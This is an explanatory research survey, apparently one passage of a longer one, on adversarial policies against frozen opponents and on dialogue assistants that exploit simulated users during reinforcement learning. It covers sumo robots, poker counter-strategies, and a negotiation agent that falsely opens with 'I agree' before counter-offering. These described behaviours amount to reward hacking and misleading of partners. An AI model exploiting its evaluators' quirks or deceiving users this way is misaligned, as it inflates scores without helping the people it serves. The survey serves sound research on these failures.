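# Adversarial policies against fixed opponents and the exploitation of simulated users

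## What happens when a policy trains against a partner that never changes

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Many tasks involve a second party, such as an opponent in a game, a teammate or a person in conversation. Training can take millions of rounds, and few people will take part in that many, so developers often substitute a frozen partner, which is a program whose behaviour rule stays the same while the learner practises. The learner can score well against it by becoming good at the task or by finding that particular partner's mistakes and provoking them repeatedly.

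In this literature, an adversarial policy is trained to beat one frozen opponent, the victim, and wins by causing the victim's errors. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed this in contests between simulated humanoid robots, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) showed it against a Go program stronger than any human. Developers now train some chat assistants in conversation with a second language model that plays the user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) warns that such an assistant may learn to exploit the quirks of its simulated user without giving better answers. The same short piece of mathematics applies to both the games and the conversations.

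### From two players to one

A policy is the rule that turns a situation into an action. It can be a lookup table or a large neural network, and it can be random, for instance "play paper 30% of the time". The reward is its score. Ding (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that the designer encodes the desired outcome in a reward function without specifying the behaviour, and learning then improves the policy until it collects as much reward as possible.

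The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T$ that gives the odds of each next state, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. An MDP has a single decision-maker. Everything else that affects the outcome, whether gravity or the fall of dice, sits inside $T$ and $R$.

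*Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) recounts that Lloyd Shapley defined the model with several decision-makers in 1953, under the name stochastic games. Markov decision processes (MDPs), which have one decision-maker, followed in 1957. In 1994, Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* brought Shapley's model into artificial intelligence. Littman objected that an MDP can represent other agents only as parts of the environment with fixed behaviour. His *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* describes an MDP as a Markov game in which the second player has only one choice in every state.

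In the notation of Gleave and colleagues, a two-player Markov game is

$$M=(S,(A_\alpha,A_v),T,(R_\alpha,R_v)).$$

Here $\alpha$ marks the learner and $v$ the partner. Both choose an action in each state, the next state depends on both actions, and each player has a reward function of its own. Now freeze the partner's policy $\pi_v$. In state $s$ the learner picks $a_\alpha$, and the partner's action $a_v$ is a draw from $\pi_v(\cdot\mid s)$, with odds that the state settles completely. For the learner this draw is no different from a roll of dice, so it can move into the environment:

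$$T_\alpha(s,a_\alpha)=T(s,a_\alpha,a_v),\qquad R'_\alpha(s,a_\alpha,s')=R_\alpha(s,a_\alpha,a_v,s'),\qquad a_v\sim\pi_v(\cdot\mid s).$$

Averaging over the partner's possible moves makes the embedding visible. The probability of reaching state $s'$ becomes

$$T_\alpha(s'\mid s,a_\alpha)=\sum_{a_v}\pi_v(a_v\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a_\alpha,a_v).$$

With the partner's weights fixed, the game reduces to an ordinary MDP, $M_\alpha=(S,A_\alpha,T_\alpha,R'_\alpha)$, which any single-agent learning algorithm can work on. The algorithm has to play against the partner but doesn't need access to its internals. The same reduction works with more than two players. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) applies it to a seven-player board game by fixing every policy except one.

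A frozen partner follows a fixed rule, but its moves can vary. It may randomise, and it may react to everything the learner has done so far, provided the state includes that history. If the partner also learns during training, the reduction fails because $T_\alpha$ changes over time, and the learner faces what *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls a non-stationary environment.

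Fixing the partner's policy reduces the game exactly to a Markov decision process (MDP), but it changes what counts as a good policy. The partner's blunders become fixed features of the environment, and a point won from a blunder is worth as much as a point won through skill. The policy also has no reason to be unpredictable. Littman notes that every MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic, always taking the same action in the same state, whereas in a game with simultaneous moves an opponent may be able to beat every deterministic policy.

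### Best response and exploitability

The policy that earns the most against one given partner is the best response to that partner:

$$BR(\pi_v)=\arg\max_{\pi_\alpha}\; V_\alpha(\pi_\alpha,\pi_v),$$

where $V_\alpha$ is the learner's expected total reward. Training against a frozen partner is a search for this policy and for nothing else.

How much a best response can take depends on the partner's flaws. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is a value $V^*_\alpha$ that player $\alpha$ gets when both sides play perfectly. The exploitability of the frozen policy is the excess over that value:

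$$\mathrm{Expl}(\pi_v)=V_\alpha(BR(\pi_v),\pi_v)-V^*_\alpha .$$

Exploitability is zero for a perfect player and positive for everyone else. Two policies form a Nash equilibrium when neither can gain by changing alone, and in zero-sum games equilibrium policies have zero exploitability.

Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for a large game. According to Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, the exact calculation is barely feasible for a two-player form of limit poker with roughly $10^{14}$ decision points, and Go has about $10^{170}$. They instead train a best response by reinforcement learning and measure how much it wins, which gives a lower bound. If a trained adversary wins 90% of its games, the victim is at least that exploitable. If the adversary fails, the training may just have been too short or the method too weak.

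Exploitability is also a weaker measure of strength than it may seem. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. They suggest also measuring how much training an adversary needs before it starts to win, which easily distinguishes the two programs.

### A frozen rock-paper-scissors player

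Take a frozen player who chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The game has a single state, so the transition function drops out and the partner appears only in the reward. Always playing paper earns

$$0.4\cdot 1+0.3\cdot 0+0.3\cdot(-1)=0.1$$

a game. Rock earns 0 and scissors loses 0.1. A mixture only averages these three numbers, so no mixture does better than pure paper, and "always paper" is the best response.

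| Policy | Average per game against the frozen player | Opponent that beats it by most | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.1 | always scissors | 1 |
| Paper half the time, otherwise an even random choice | 0.05 | always scissors | 0.5 |
| One third each | 0 | none | 0 |
| The frozen player itself | 0 | always paper | 0.1 |

A policy that always plays paper loses every game to a player who always chooses scissors, so its exploitability is 1, ten times that of the fixed partner it beats. As the learner moves toward this policy, each 0.01 points it gains against the partner lowers its worst-case score by 0.1 points, as the middle row of the table shows. This loss doesn't show up in training because the learner only plays against the fixed partner.

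Making the partner better does not help much. Suppose the frozen player is almost perfect and chooses rock 34%, paper 33% and scissors 33%. Always playing paper now gains only 0.01 a game, but it is still the best response and still has an exploitability of 1. When the flaw is smaller, the exploit gains less and takes longer to find, but the resulting policy is just as extreme, at least if training runs to the end.

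*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) matched 43 hand-written bots from competitions of the early 2000s against each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. The bot that always plays paper lost 613.5 points a match on average, and 999.2 against its worst opponent in the group. The researchers also trained learning algorithms against each bot separately. The best exploiter they found for each bot won 420 points a match on average, with a range from about 5 to the full 1,000.

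Exploiting others need not leave a player open to exploitation. In the same tournament, Greenberg, the winner of the second competition, took 288 points a match from the field, and no bot in the group took more than about 4 from it. Greenberg predicts its opponent's moves during the match and switches strategy as the evidence comes in, while always paper is brittle because it is fixed in advance to suit one opponent.

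Littman tested this in 1994 with a two-player toy soccer game on a four-by-five grid. One policy, trained with the standard Q-learning algorithm against a fixed opponent that moved at random, won 99.4% of its completed games against that opponent but 26.1% against a hand-written player. Littman then froze the policy and trained a challenger against it, and the policy won none of 5,500 games. A second policy, trained against the same random opponent with an algorithm that prepares for the worst case, still won 35% against its own challenger.

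The frozen partner only partly explains the collapse, since a Q-learning policy that had trained against another learner also won no games against its challenger. Littman attributed the collapse largely to determinism, because Q-learning searches for a deterministic policy and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence.

### Cycles and self-play

In the rock-paper-scissors example, a player who always plays paper beats the frozen player, the frozen player wins by 0.1 a game against one who always plays scissors, and always playing scissors beats always playing paper. This loop is called non-transitivity, and it means the players can't be ranked by skill. Wang and colleagues use such a loop as their test for an adversarial policy. They don't count a program that beats the victim by playing better Go. The policy must beat the victim but lose to a weaker player whom the victim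 beats, in their case a human amateur.

The standard alternative to training against a fixed opponent is self-play, in which an agent plays against itself or its own earlier versions. The opponent improves as the agent does, so a trick that works against an earlier version should stop working. Yet each step of basic self-play still trains the agent against a fixed opponent, its latest snapshot. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) explains that these steps add up to overall progress only if a version that beats its predecessor also beats all the versions before that. This condition fails in rock-paper-scissors. The best response to rock is paper, the best response to paper is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock, so the agent can beat its predecessor at every step without improving overall.

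There were decent reasons to hope that cycles would be less of a problem in more complex games. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, and Wang and colleagues cite an argument from 2020 that real games such as Go become more transitive as skill rises, so cycles should mainly affect weak players. The robots and the Go program that researchers later attacked were all trained through self-play, which makes them a much harder test of that hope than a rock-paper-scissors player that favours rock.

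### The simulated user as partner

A user simulator is a program, now usually a language model, that plays the human side of a conversation. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) notes that collecting conversations by hand is slow and expensive, and *SimulatorArena* (2025) presents simulators as a cheap substitute for people in multi-turn tests of an assistant. Simulators are also useful for training because, as Suh and colleagues mention, a half-trained model can't harm a simulated user.

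Two kinds of simulated user are common. A role-playing simulator is a general language model instructed to act as a user. It needs no human data, and its turns tend to be more cooperative and better organised than those of real people. A fine-tuned simulator is a language model trained on what real users wrote to produce the user's turns.

Either kind fits into the partner's place in the formulas. The assistant is the learner and its reply $a_t$ is the action. The state is the conversation so far, $o_t$, together with the user's goal $z$, which the assistant cannot see. The simulator $u$ supplies the next message $x_{t+1}$, and the new conversation is the old one with the reply and the message added:

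$$T_\alpha(o_{t+1}\mid o_t,a_t,z)=u(x_{t+1}\mid o_t,a_t,z),\qquad o_{t+1}=(o_t,a_t,x_{t+1}).$$

Suh and colleagues state that the user is the transition function of the assistant's environment. They add that a role-playing model makes this function nearly deterministic, while people rephrase, skip steps and get annoyed. *MIMESIS* (2026) follows the same scheme, first training a simulator on human conversations and then holding it fixed while the assistant learns. In *EAU* (2026), the environment consists of a part that responds deterministically to software commands and a user that responds at random. The assistant may have to negotiate with the user or persuade it.

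The partner can act as well as talk. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) model technical support as a two-player game in which the simulated customer can switch a mock phone out of airplane mode when the assistant asks. The players share one reward, which depends on whether the phone works at the end. Barres and colleagues report an error rate of 16% for the telecom customer and 40% for the retail customer of an earlier benchmark, with critical errors at 6% and 12%. They measured these rates while testing assistants, not training them, but an assistant that trained with either customer would have those errors in its transition function.

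One difference from board games lies in the reward. The rules of Go say who won. In a conversation somebody has to build the scorer as well, and it may be a check of a database or, as in the experiments of Suh and colleagues, two language models that grade the whole exchange. An assistant can therefore profit from a flaw in the simulated user or from a flaw in the judge, and a rising score does not reveal which. (How closely the frozen user itself resembles a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour in place of a human judge, is a separate question.)

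The larger difference is in purpose. The game researcher wants to beat the frozen agent, so the attack succeeds even if the winning policy fails against every other opponent. That failure is even good evidence that the policy found a weakness specific to the frozen agent. The assistant's developer cares about the simulator only as a stand-in for real people. Let $J(\pi,u)$ be the score of assistant $\pi$ with simulator $u$, and $J(\pi,h)$ its score with real people $h$. Training raises $J(\pi,u)$, but the developer wants a high $J(\pi,h)$.

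Simulator exploitation is a rise in score that comes from the simulator's quirks and does not carry over to real users. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each, is a model of human opponents. If the model is right, always playing paper is the best policy to deploy. If people in fact choose rock 30%, paper 30% and scissors 40% of the time, the same policy loses an average of 0.1 a game, and choosing evenly at random would be better. An error of ten percentage points on two of the three moves is enough to turn a gain into a loss. Whether the policy has adapted usefully or exploited the simulator therefore depends on how people play, which cannot be learned from further training with the simulator.

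Formal exploitability is also a poor measure for an assistant, because it depends on the worst possible user, and an assistant and its user mostly want the same outcome. Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games because even an optimal policy may be exploitable in a collaborative task such as driving, where a good driver relies on others to behave sensibly. A more informative check is a cross-partner test, which pairs the trained policy with partners that were not in its training, ideally people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) makes this comparison on 165 customer-service tasks. It replaces the simulated user with human ones and leaves the assistant and the reward check unchanged, so any change in the score comes from the partner.

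## 2005 to 2018: Early warnings from dialogue systems, poker and negotiation

The idea of a cross-partner test is at least twenty years old, and the comparison of simulated and human customers on 165 tasks is a recent example. Dialogue researchers tested policies with a different simulated user in 2005, and poker researchers tested them against a different opponent in 2007. Both found policies that did very well with the partner they had trained for and badly with others, and the two fields had no common name for the problem.

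### Simulated users for spoken dialogue systems

A task-oriented dialogue system helps a person with a defined job, such as finding a restaurant. One component, the dialogue manager, decides whether to ask a question, confirm an answer or make an offer. Reinforcement learning can tune these decisions, but it needs on the order of ten thousand dialogues, and a recorded collection usually holds about a thousand. Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues (2007), in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, filled the gap with a simulated user that runs on hand-written rules. (A POMDP is an MDP whose state the learner can only estimate, in this case because the system often mishears people.)

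The simulator begins each conversation with a random goal, say a central bar that serves beer, and a list of facts to find out, such as the bar's name, address and phone number. It turns every item into a dialogue act, a unit of meaning like "inform: area = central" or "request: phone", and stacks the acts by priority in an agenda, with a goodbye at the bottom. On each turn the simulator takes one or more acts off the top and sends them to the system, whose reply can add new ones. If the system offers a wine bar and asks about price, the rules put a correction about the beer on top of the agenda and the price range just below it, so the simulated user corrects the drink first and mentions the price a turn later.

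A policy trained with this partner also worked with human users. Forty people held 160 conversations with it, and 145 of those conversations ended with a correct recommendation, even though the speech recogniser had a word error rate of about 30%. Schatzmann and colleagues cautioned that the policy was not necessarily optimal, and they had no second policy to compare it with.

Two years earlier, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues (2005) at the same Cambridge laboratory had objected, in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, that developers usually tested a strategy on the simulated user it was trained with, which amounts to testing on the training data. They built three simulated users from 697 recorded conversations between 97 people and four hand-written travel-booking systems. The simplest, the Bigram model, chooses the user's next act based only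 on the system's last act. The Levin model follows more of the usual structure of a conversation, and the Pietquin model adds a simple goal, memory and level of satisfaction.

The researchers used each model to train a strategy for booking a flight, which required filling in and confirming the origin, destination, date and time. A test conversation earned 25 points for each item filled and 25 more for each item confirmed, and lost one point for every system action. The strategy trained on the Bigram model averaged 129.9 points when tested on that model, 20% more than the best hand-written system. When tested on the Pietquin model, it averaged 62.9, well below the good hand-written systems. However, strategies trained on the two better models did about as well on the Bigram model as the Bigram strategy did.

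The Bigram strategy exploited a specific gap in the Bigram user model. A dialogue system can confirm an item implicitly by mentioning it in passing, and people in the recordings sometimes replied to turns that contained an implicit confirmation. The Bigram model could not learn that an implicit confirmation alone often gets no reply, so its strategy sent implicit confirmations with nothing else in the turn and got answers. The Pietquin model seldom answers such turns, so against it the strategy could go several turns without a reply while the penalty for length grew.

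All three simulated users shared a second flaw, so the cross-partner scores didn't reveal it. They never misunderstood or hung up when asked for many items at once, as people are likely to do. Every learned strategy opened by asking for all four items together. On average, the learned strategies requested more than 90% of the missing items in each state, while the hand-written systems requested between 24% and 43%. Schatzmann and colleagues suspected that the good scores came partly from the simulated users' excessive cooperation. They had no human trial to test this, so they checked whether recorded conversations that resembled a learned strategy had gone better, and found correlations of 0.28 for the Pietquin strategy and 0.16 for the Bigram strategy. These results support the ranking of the two strategies, but are little evidence about the four-question opening, because no recorded system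 had used it.

Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016), in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, considered simulators with hand-written rules safer than those learned from data. They warned that an agent could easily learn the loopholes of a learned simulator, which would make the agent's measured quality "misleadingly high".

The next large comparison does not fit that advice very well. In *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on 1,609 conversations about restaurants to write the user's sentences itself. They trained five policies with this simulator and five with the agenda-based one, for 4,000 dialogues each, and tested every policy on both. For a trial with people, they then picked two policies from each group of five, the one that had done best on the neural simulator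 and the one that had done best on the agenda-based simulator.

| Training partner | Success with neural simulator (average of five) | Success with agenda-based simulator (average of five) | Success with people (two policies, 250 dialogues each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural simulator | 96.6% | 94.0% | 91.8% and 93.4% |
| Agenda-based simulator | 45.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% and 88.5% |

Policies trained with the hand-written simulator were nearly perfect with it but failed more than half the time with the neural one. With people, the gap between the two groups of policies shrank from about 50 percentage points to between two and five. One agenda-trained policy succeeded in 71.5% of its dialogues with the neural simulator and 90.0% with people. The measures differ somewhat, because in the human trial the users judged success themselves and every goal was achievable. Still, a policy that does badly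 with an unfamiliar simulator evidently may not do as badly with people. The cross-partner test did rank the two training partners correctly, though even this is a little uncertain because 250 dialogues leave a sampling error of about two points on each figure.

Kreyssig and colleagues also saw signs that policies overfitted to the neural simulator. Between 1,000 and 4,000 training dialogues, the average success rate of policies trained with it rose from 95.4% to 96.6% on the neural simulator but fell from 97.3% to 94.0% on the agenda-based one. In the human trial, the policy that had done best on the simulator it was not trained with won in both pairs, though by margins of about 1.5 points that could easily be due to chance.

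One remedy was to keep updating the simulated user during training. *Deep Dyna-Q* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2018) trained the policy on both real and simulated conversations, and kept retraining the user model on the real ones. A follow-up, *Discriminative Deep Dyna-Q* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2018), included a control version whose user model stayed frozen. The task was booking cinema tickets, and the rule-based simulator of Li and colleagues stood in for real users. With four simulated batches of experience for every real one, the policy reached 80.7% success after 300 rounds of training with the updated model and 22.7% with the frozen one. With nine simulated batches, the figures were 48.0% and zero.

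These are averages of three runs with 50 test dialogues each, so the values are rough, but the difference is very large. It isn't clear how much of the difference comes from exploitation. The frozen model predicted both the user's reply and the reward, and a policy that learns mostly from inaccurate conversations could also fail without finding any particular loophole.

### Best responses in poker

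Poker researchers could study the problem more directly, because they had a collection of finished programs and could estimate a best response to each. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) studied two-player limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about $9\times10^{17}$ game states. They let each target program play millions of hands against a trivial opponent and counted how often the program took each action in each kind of situation. They then computed the best response to those frequencies in a simplified version of the game with about $6\times10^{9}$ states.

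Winnings here are in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 units a hand, and an edge of 10 takes over a million hands to confirm. Each counter-strategy beat its own target. The one aimed at a strong program called PsOpti4 won 137 units a hand, compared with 75 for the best earlier result. The same counter-strategy lost to all seven other programs in the test, by between 85 and 231 units a hand.

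A60, a failed experimental program, lost 2,170 units a hand to the counter-strategy aimed at it, almost three times what it would have lost by always folding. A program close to a Nash equilibrium also beat it, by 93 units a hand. Yet A60 beat all six counter-strategies aimed at other programs. A best response is optimized only against the moves its target makes, so it can be weak against other moves, and A60 made some of those. Even a small change in the target reduced a counter-strategy's winnings. Two of the targets came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run, but the counter-strategy to one won about 30% less from the other than the counter-strategy designed for that program did.

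Johanson and colleagues' remedy is the restricted Nash response. Suppose the model describes last year's version of a program, and this year's version plays perhaps 75% of its hands the same way. The learner then prepares for an opponent who follows the model $\pi_v$ with probability $p$ and otherwise plays whatever hurts the learner most:

$$\max_{\pi_\alpha}\;\min_{\pi'}\;\Big[\,p\,V_\alpha(\pi_\alpha,\pi_v)+(1-p)\,V_\alpha(\pi_\alpha,\pi')\Big].$$

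At $p=1$ this is the ordinary best response, and at $p=0$ it is equilibrium play. Johanson and colleagues proved that for any $p$ above zero, no strategy with the same or lower exploitability wins more against the model than this one does.

The frozen rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock 40% of the time shows how the restricted Nash response changes with $p$. When $p$ is below 5/6, the response is to choose evenly at random, because the flaw is too small to be worth any risk. Between 5/6 and 20/21, it is to play rock a third of the time and paper two thirds, which earns 0.067 a game against the frozen player and has an exploitability of 1/3. Only above 20/21 is it to always play paper, which earns 0.1 with an exploitability of 1. The mix of rock and paper is better on both counts than playing paper half the time and otherwise choosing at random, which earns 0.05 and has an exploitability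 of 0.5. The mix avoids scissors, the only move that loses to the frozen player on average.

For the poker programs, Johanson and colleagues chose $p$ so that each response had an exploitability of about 100 units in the simplified game.

| Strategy | Against its own target | Worst result against the others | Average over all eight opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to PsOpti4 | 137 | −231 | −129 |
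| Restricted Nash response to PsOpti4 | 85 | −23 | 43 |
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | −45 | 78 |
| Near-equilibrium program | no target | 0 | 56 |

The safer response to PsOpti4 kept more than half of the gain and nearly eliminated the losses. The safer response to A60 gave up about three quarters of a very large gain. Whether a safer response beats playing near equilibrium depends on how much the player knows about the opponent. Three of the seven restricted responses averaged less than the near-equilibrium program's 56 units, even though each average includes the result against the opponent the response was built to exploit.

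The method did better when a program could switch between responses during a match. Johanson and colleagues gave one program four restricted responses and another four best responses, and each learned over 1,000 hands which response to use. They then tested both against two competition programs from independent developers, which had played no part in building the responses. The program with restricted responses won more against these opponents than the near-equilibrium player did, while the one with pure best responses did poorly.

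The calculation requires a worst-case opponent. A computer can find one in a simplified card game, but nobody had a comparable way to find the worst possible conversation partner.

### Bargaining with a frozen imitator

In *Deal or No Deal* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained an agent to bargain in English. Two players see the same five to seven books, hats and balls, and each has private values for them that add up to 10 points. They chat, and if they agree on a division, each scores the value of what it receives. Otherwise both get zero. The team collected 5,808 such conversations between people and trained a neural network to imitate them. The network wrote fluent English but gave in too easily.

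To make a tougher negotiator, Lewis and colleagues continued training a copy of the imitator with reinforcement learning against the frozen original. They had first tried updating both agents, but the pair drifted away from human language. To further guard against this drift, they trained the learner on the human conversations for one update after every four reinforcement learning updates. They also tested a planning method in which the agent writes ten candidate messages, uses its own model to simulate how the conversation might continue after each, and sends the most promising one.

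| Agent | Points against frozen imitator | Points with people | Deals reached with imitator | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 87.9% | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 89.9% | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 92.9% | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 94.4% | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score by 1.7 points against the frozen partner but lowered it by 0.4 with people. Lewis and colleagues concluded that agents trained this way outperform imitators in negotiations with people, which is true if only completed deals count (6.4 points versus 6.2). When failed negotiations count as zero, the trained agent did worse than the imitator, and the people it bargained with averaged 5.0 points, compared with 5.8 for people who bargained with the imitator. This fits the definition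 of simulator exploitation quite closely, at least for the agent without planning. Planning on its own added 1.9 points against the imitator and 0.5 with people, so its benefit partly carried over.

The transcripts suggest how it happened. The trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked better on the imitator than on people, who often preferred no deal to giving in. The agent that combined both methods also often opened messages with "I agree" and then made a counter-offer. In the human conversations, those words usually came near the end, and the other side seldom kept bargaining after them. Lewis and colleagues suspect the agent had learned that its partner would seldom do so either. People who encountered this tactic found it frustrating.

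Freezing the partner therefore had two effects that are hard to separate. It gave the learner a reason to keep using human English, since a private code would not work on a partner that spoke only English, but it also kept the partner from learning to refuse a repeated demand. Freezing did not fully protect the learner's language either. The trained agent predicted human messages slightly less well than the imitator did, and *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) cites the bargaining agent as a case where reinforcement learning made utterances ungrammatical.

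He and colleagues separated the choice of a negotiating move from its wording. Their learner chooses only a coarse act, such as "propose: price = 150", and a second component picks suitable wording from messages that people wrote. Reinforcement learning then can't damage the English, although it could presumably still find offers that only one particular partner would accept. In some settings, both sides could also be trained together. Kwan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods*, mention a 2014 experiment in which two negotiating agents learned from each other, without a simulated user, and got satisfactory results.

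Researchers also keep a partner fixed to compare methods. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019) tested new training methods on the task from *Deal or No Deal*, using the same user simulator for every model for fairness. This makes the scores comparable, but it may also favour whichever method is best at finding that simulator's weak points.

### Partners that learned together

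Updating both sides does not remove the dependence on a particular partner. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents simultaneously, with each treating the other as part of its environment. They repeated every experiment several times, changing only the random seed, then paired agents from different runs.

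The scores form a table called a joint-policy correlation matrix. Its diagonal holds the results of pairs that trained together, and the other cells hold the results of strangers. If $\bar D$ is the average on the diagonal and $\bar O$ the average elsewhere, the proportional loss is

$$R_-=\frac{\bar D-\bar O}{\bar D}.$$

In a laser-tag game, each agent sees only part of a small maze and earns a point for tagging the other. On the easiest map, pairs of agents that had trained together scored a combined 30.44 points, while pairs that had trained separately scored 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. The loss was 62.5% and 71.7% on two harder maps. It was close to zero in two other games, one about collecting apples and one about reaching a destination, presumably because the agents had little need to coordinate.

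The remedy in the same paper, policy-space response oracles, still uses frozen partners, but many of them. Each player starts with one random policy. In every round the method plays all existing policies against each other, records the results in a table, and derives from the table a weight $\sigma_k$ for each opposing policy $\pi_k$. It then freezes those policies and trains a new one against the weighted mixture,

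$$\pi'=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_k \sigma_k\,V_\alpha(\pi,\pi_k),$$

adds the result to the collection and starts again. Putting all the weight on the latest opponent gives a plain chain of best responses, which can go round in circles. Lanctot and colleagues instead made sure that every older policy kept some weight, so that a new policy could not afford to forget how to play against it. The method has since grown into a family with a survey of its own, *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), and new variants still appear, among them *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026).

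A faster version that trains ten levels of policies in parallel cut the loss in score between agents that had not trained together to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0% on the three laser-tag maps. On the hardest map, the joint score of these pairs rose from 5.71 to 15.90, while the score of pairs that had trained together fell only slightly, from 20.15 to 18.72. In a small poker game, the method won more from fixed opponents than neural fictitious self-play did, but was more exploitable. Johanson and colleagues had found the same trade-off between beating fixed opponents and being hard to exploit ten years earlier.

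The unfamiliar partners in the laser-tag tests had all trained with the same algorithm on the same map. A person, or an agent built differently, would differ far more from the training partners, so the remaining losses of 5% to 15% are probably at the low end of what an unfamiliar partner would cause.

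## 2019 to 2021: Simulated robots that win by falling over

The laser-tag agents of 2017 did badly with partners they hadn't trained with, which isn't very surprising, since each had trained with only one. Self-play seemed to have made the simulated robots that a team at OpenAI released in 2018 much more robust. They had learned to wrestle, run and take penalty kicks by playing against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, and they could beat a range of opponents. One of them also coped well when the OpenAI team pushed it with random forces.

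Gleave and colleagues tested this in 2019 by freezing these robots' policies and training new opponents against them. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Adam Gleave recalled that he had not expected the attack to work, because the new opponents would start from random movements and have no easier victims to practise on, but his co-author Michael Dennis kept trying.

### The games and the attack

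The four games run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which a policy moves a robot by applying force to its joints. Three use two-legged humanoid robots, and the fourth uses four-legged robots called "ants".

| Game | Who wins | Frozen victims |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | The runner if it reaches the finish line, otherwise the blocker | 1 runner |
| Kick and Defend | The kicker if it scores, otherwise the goalkeeper, provided it stays near the goal | 3 kickers |
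| Sumo Humans | The wrestler still standing after the other falls | 3 wrestlers |
| Sumo Ants | The same, with four-legged robots | 4 wrestlers |

Each robot receives as input the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints. The adversary can therefore change the victim's input only by moving its own body, within the limits of the simulated physics. Earlier attacks on reinforcement learning altered the victim's input directly, for example by adding noise to an image. Gleave told Filan that such attacks were unrealistic, since anyone who already controls a robot's sensors could break it much more easily in other ways.

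The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million, less than 3% as many, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. It had black-box access to the victim, with no information about the victim's network. One adversary took about eight hours to train on four processor cores.

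The researchers trained five adversaries against each victim from different random starting points, kept the best, and ran 1,000 test games. For comparison, they tested OpenAI's trained opponents, an opponent that moved at random, and one that applied no force.

### Winning without standing up

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary never stands up. It lies contorted on the ground, and the runner falls over without touching it. The adversary won 86% of its games this way, while the normal blocker from OpenAI won 47%. The adversarial goalkeeper in Kick and Defend also collapses and wriggles on the ground without trying to block the ball. The kicker then fails to shoot properly and sometimes falls over. This goalkeeper won more often than normal goalkeepers, at least against the middle one of the three kickers.

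In Sumo Humans, a wrestler that falls over loses, so the adversary could not win by falling over. It learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponents. Kneeling is less clearly an exploit than falling over, because a kneeling robot is hard to knock over and the aim of the game is to stay up. The adversaries in Sumo Ants did poorly.

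In the two games with separate roles, the adversary played the side that wins if nothing happens. Gleave told Filan that his team tried adversarial kickers early on, but goalkeepers seemed to work better. A kicker would have to make the goalkeeper malfunction and then score, which is harder to learn. The best results therefore show that an adversary can stop a frozen agent from completing its task, but they are weaker evidence that it could also complete a task of its own.

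### Why the victims fall

Gleave and colleagues suspected that the adversary won by influencing the victim's observations. To test this, they "masked" the victim by replacing its readings of the opponent's position with constant values typical of the start of a game. They left the victim's policy and the adversary unchanged.

| Runner in You Shall Not Pass | Games won by normal blocker | Games won by adversary |
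|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Masked | 78% | 1% |

Masking the runner's view of its opponent makes it do worse against a normal blocker. But the masked runner reaches the line 99% of the time against the adversary, so the adversary's body can hardly have been in the way.

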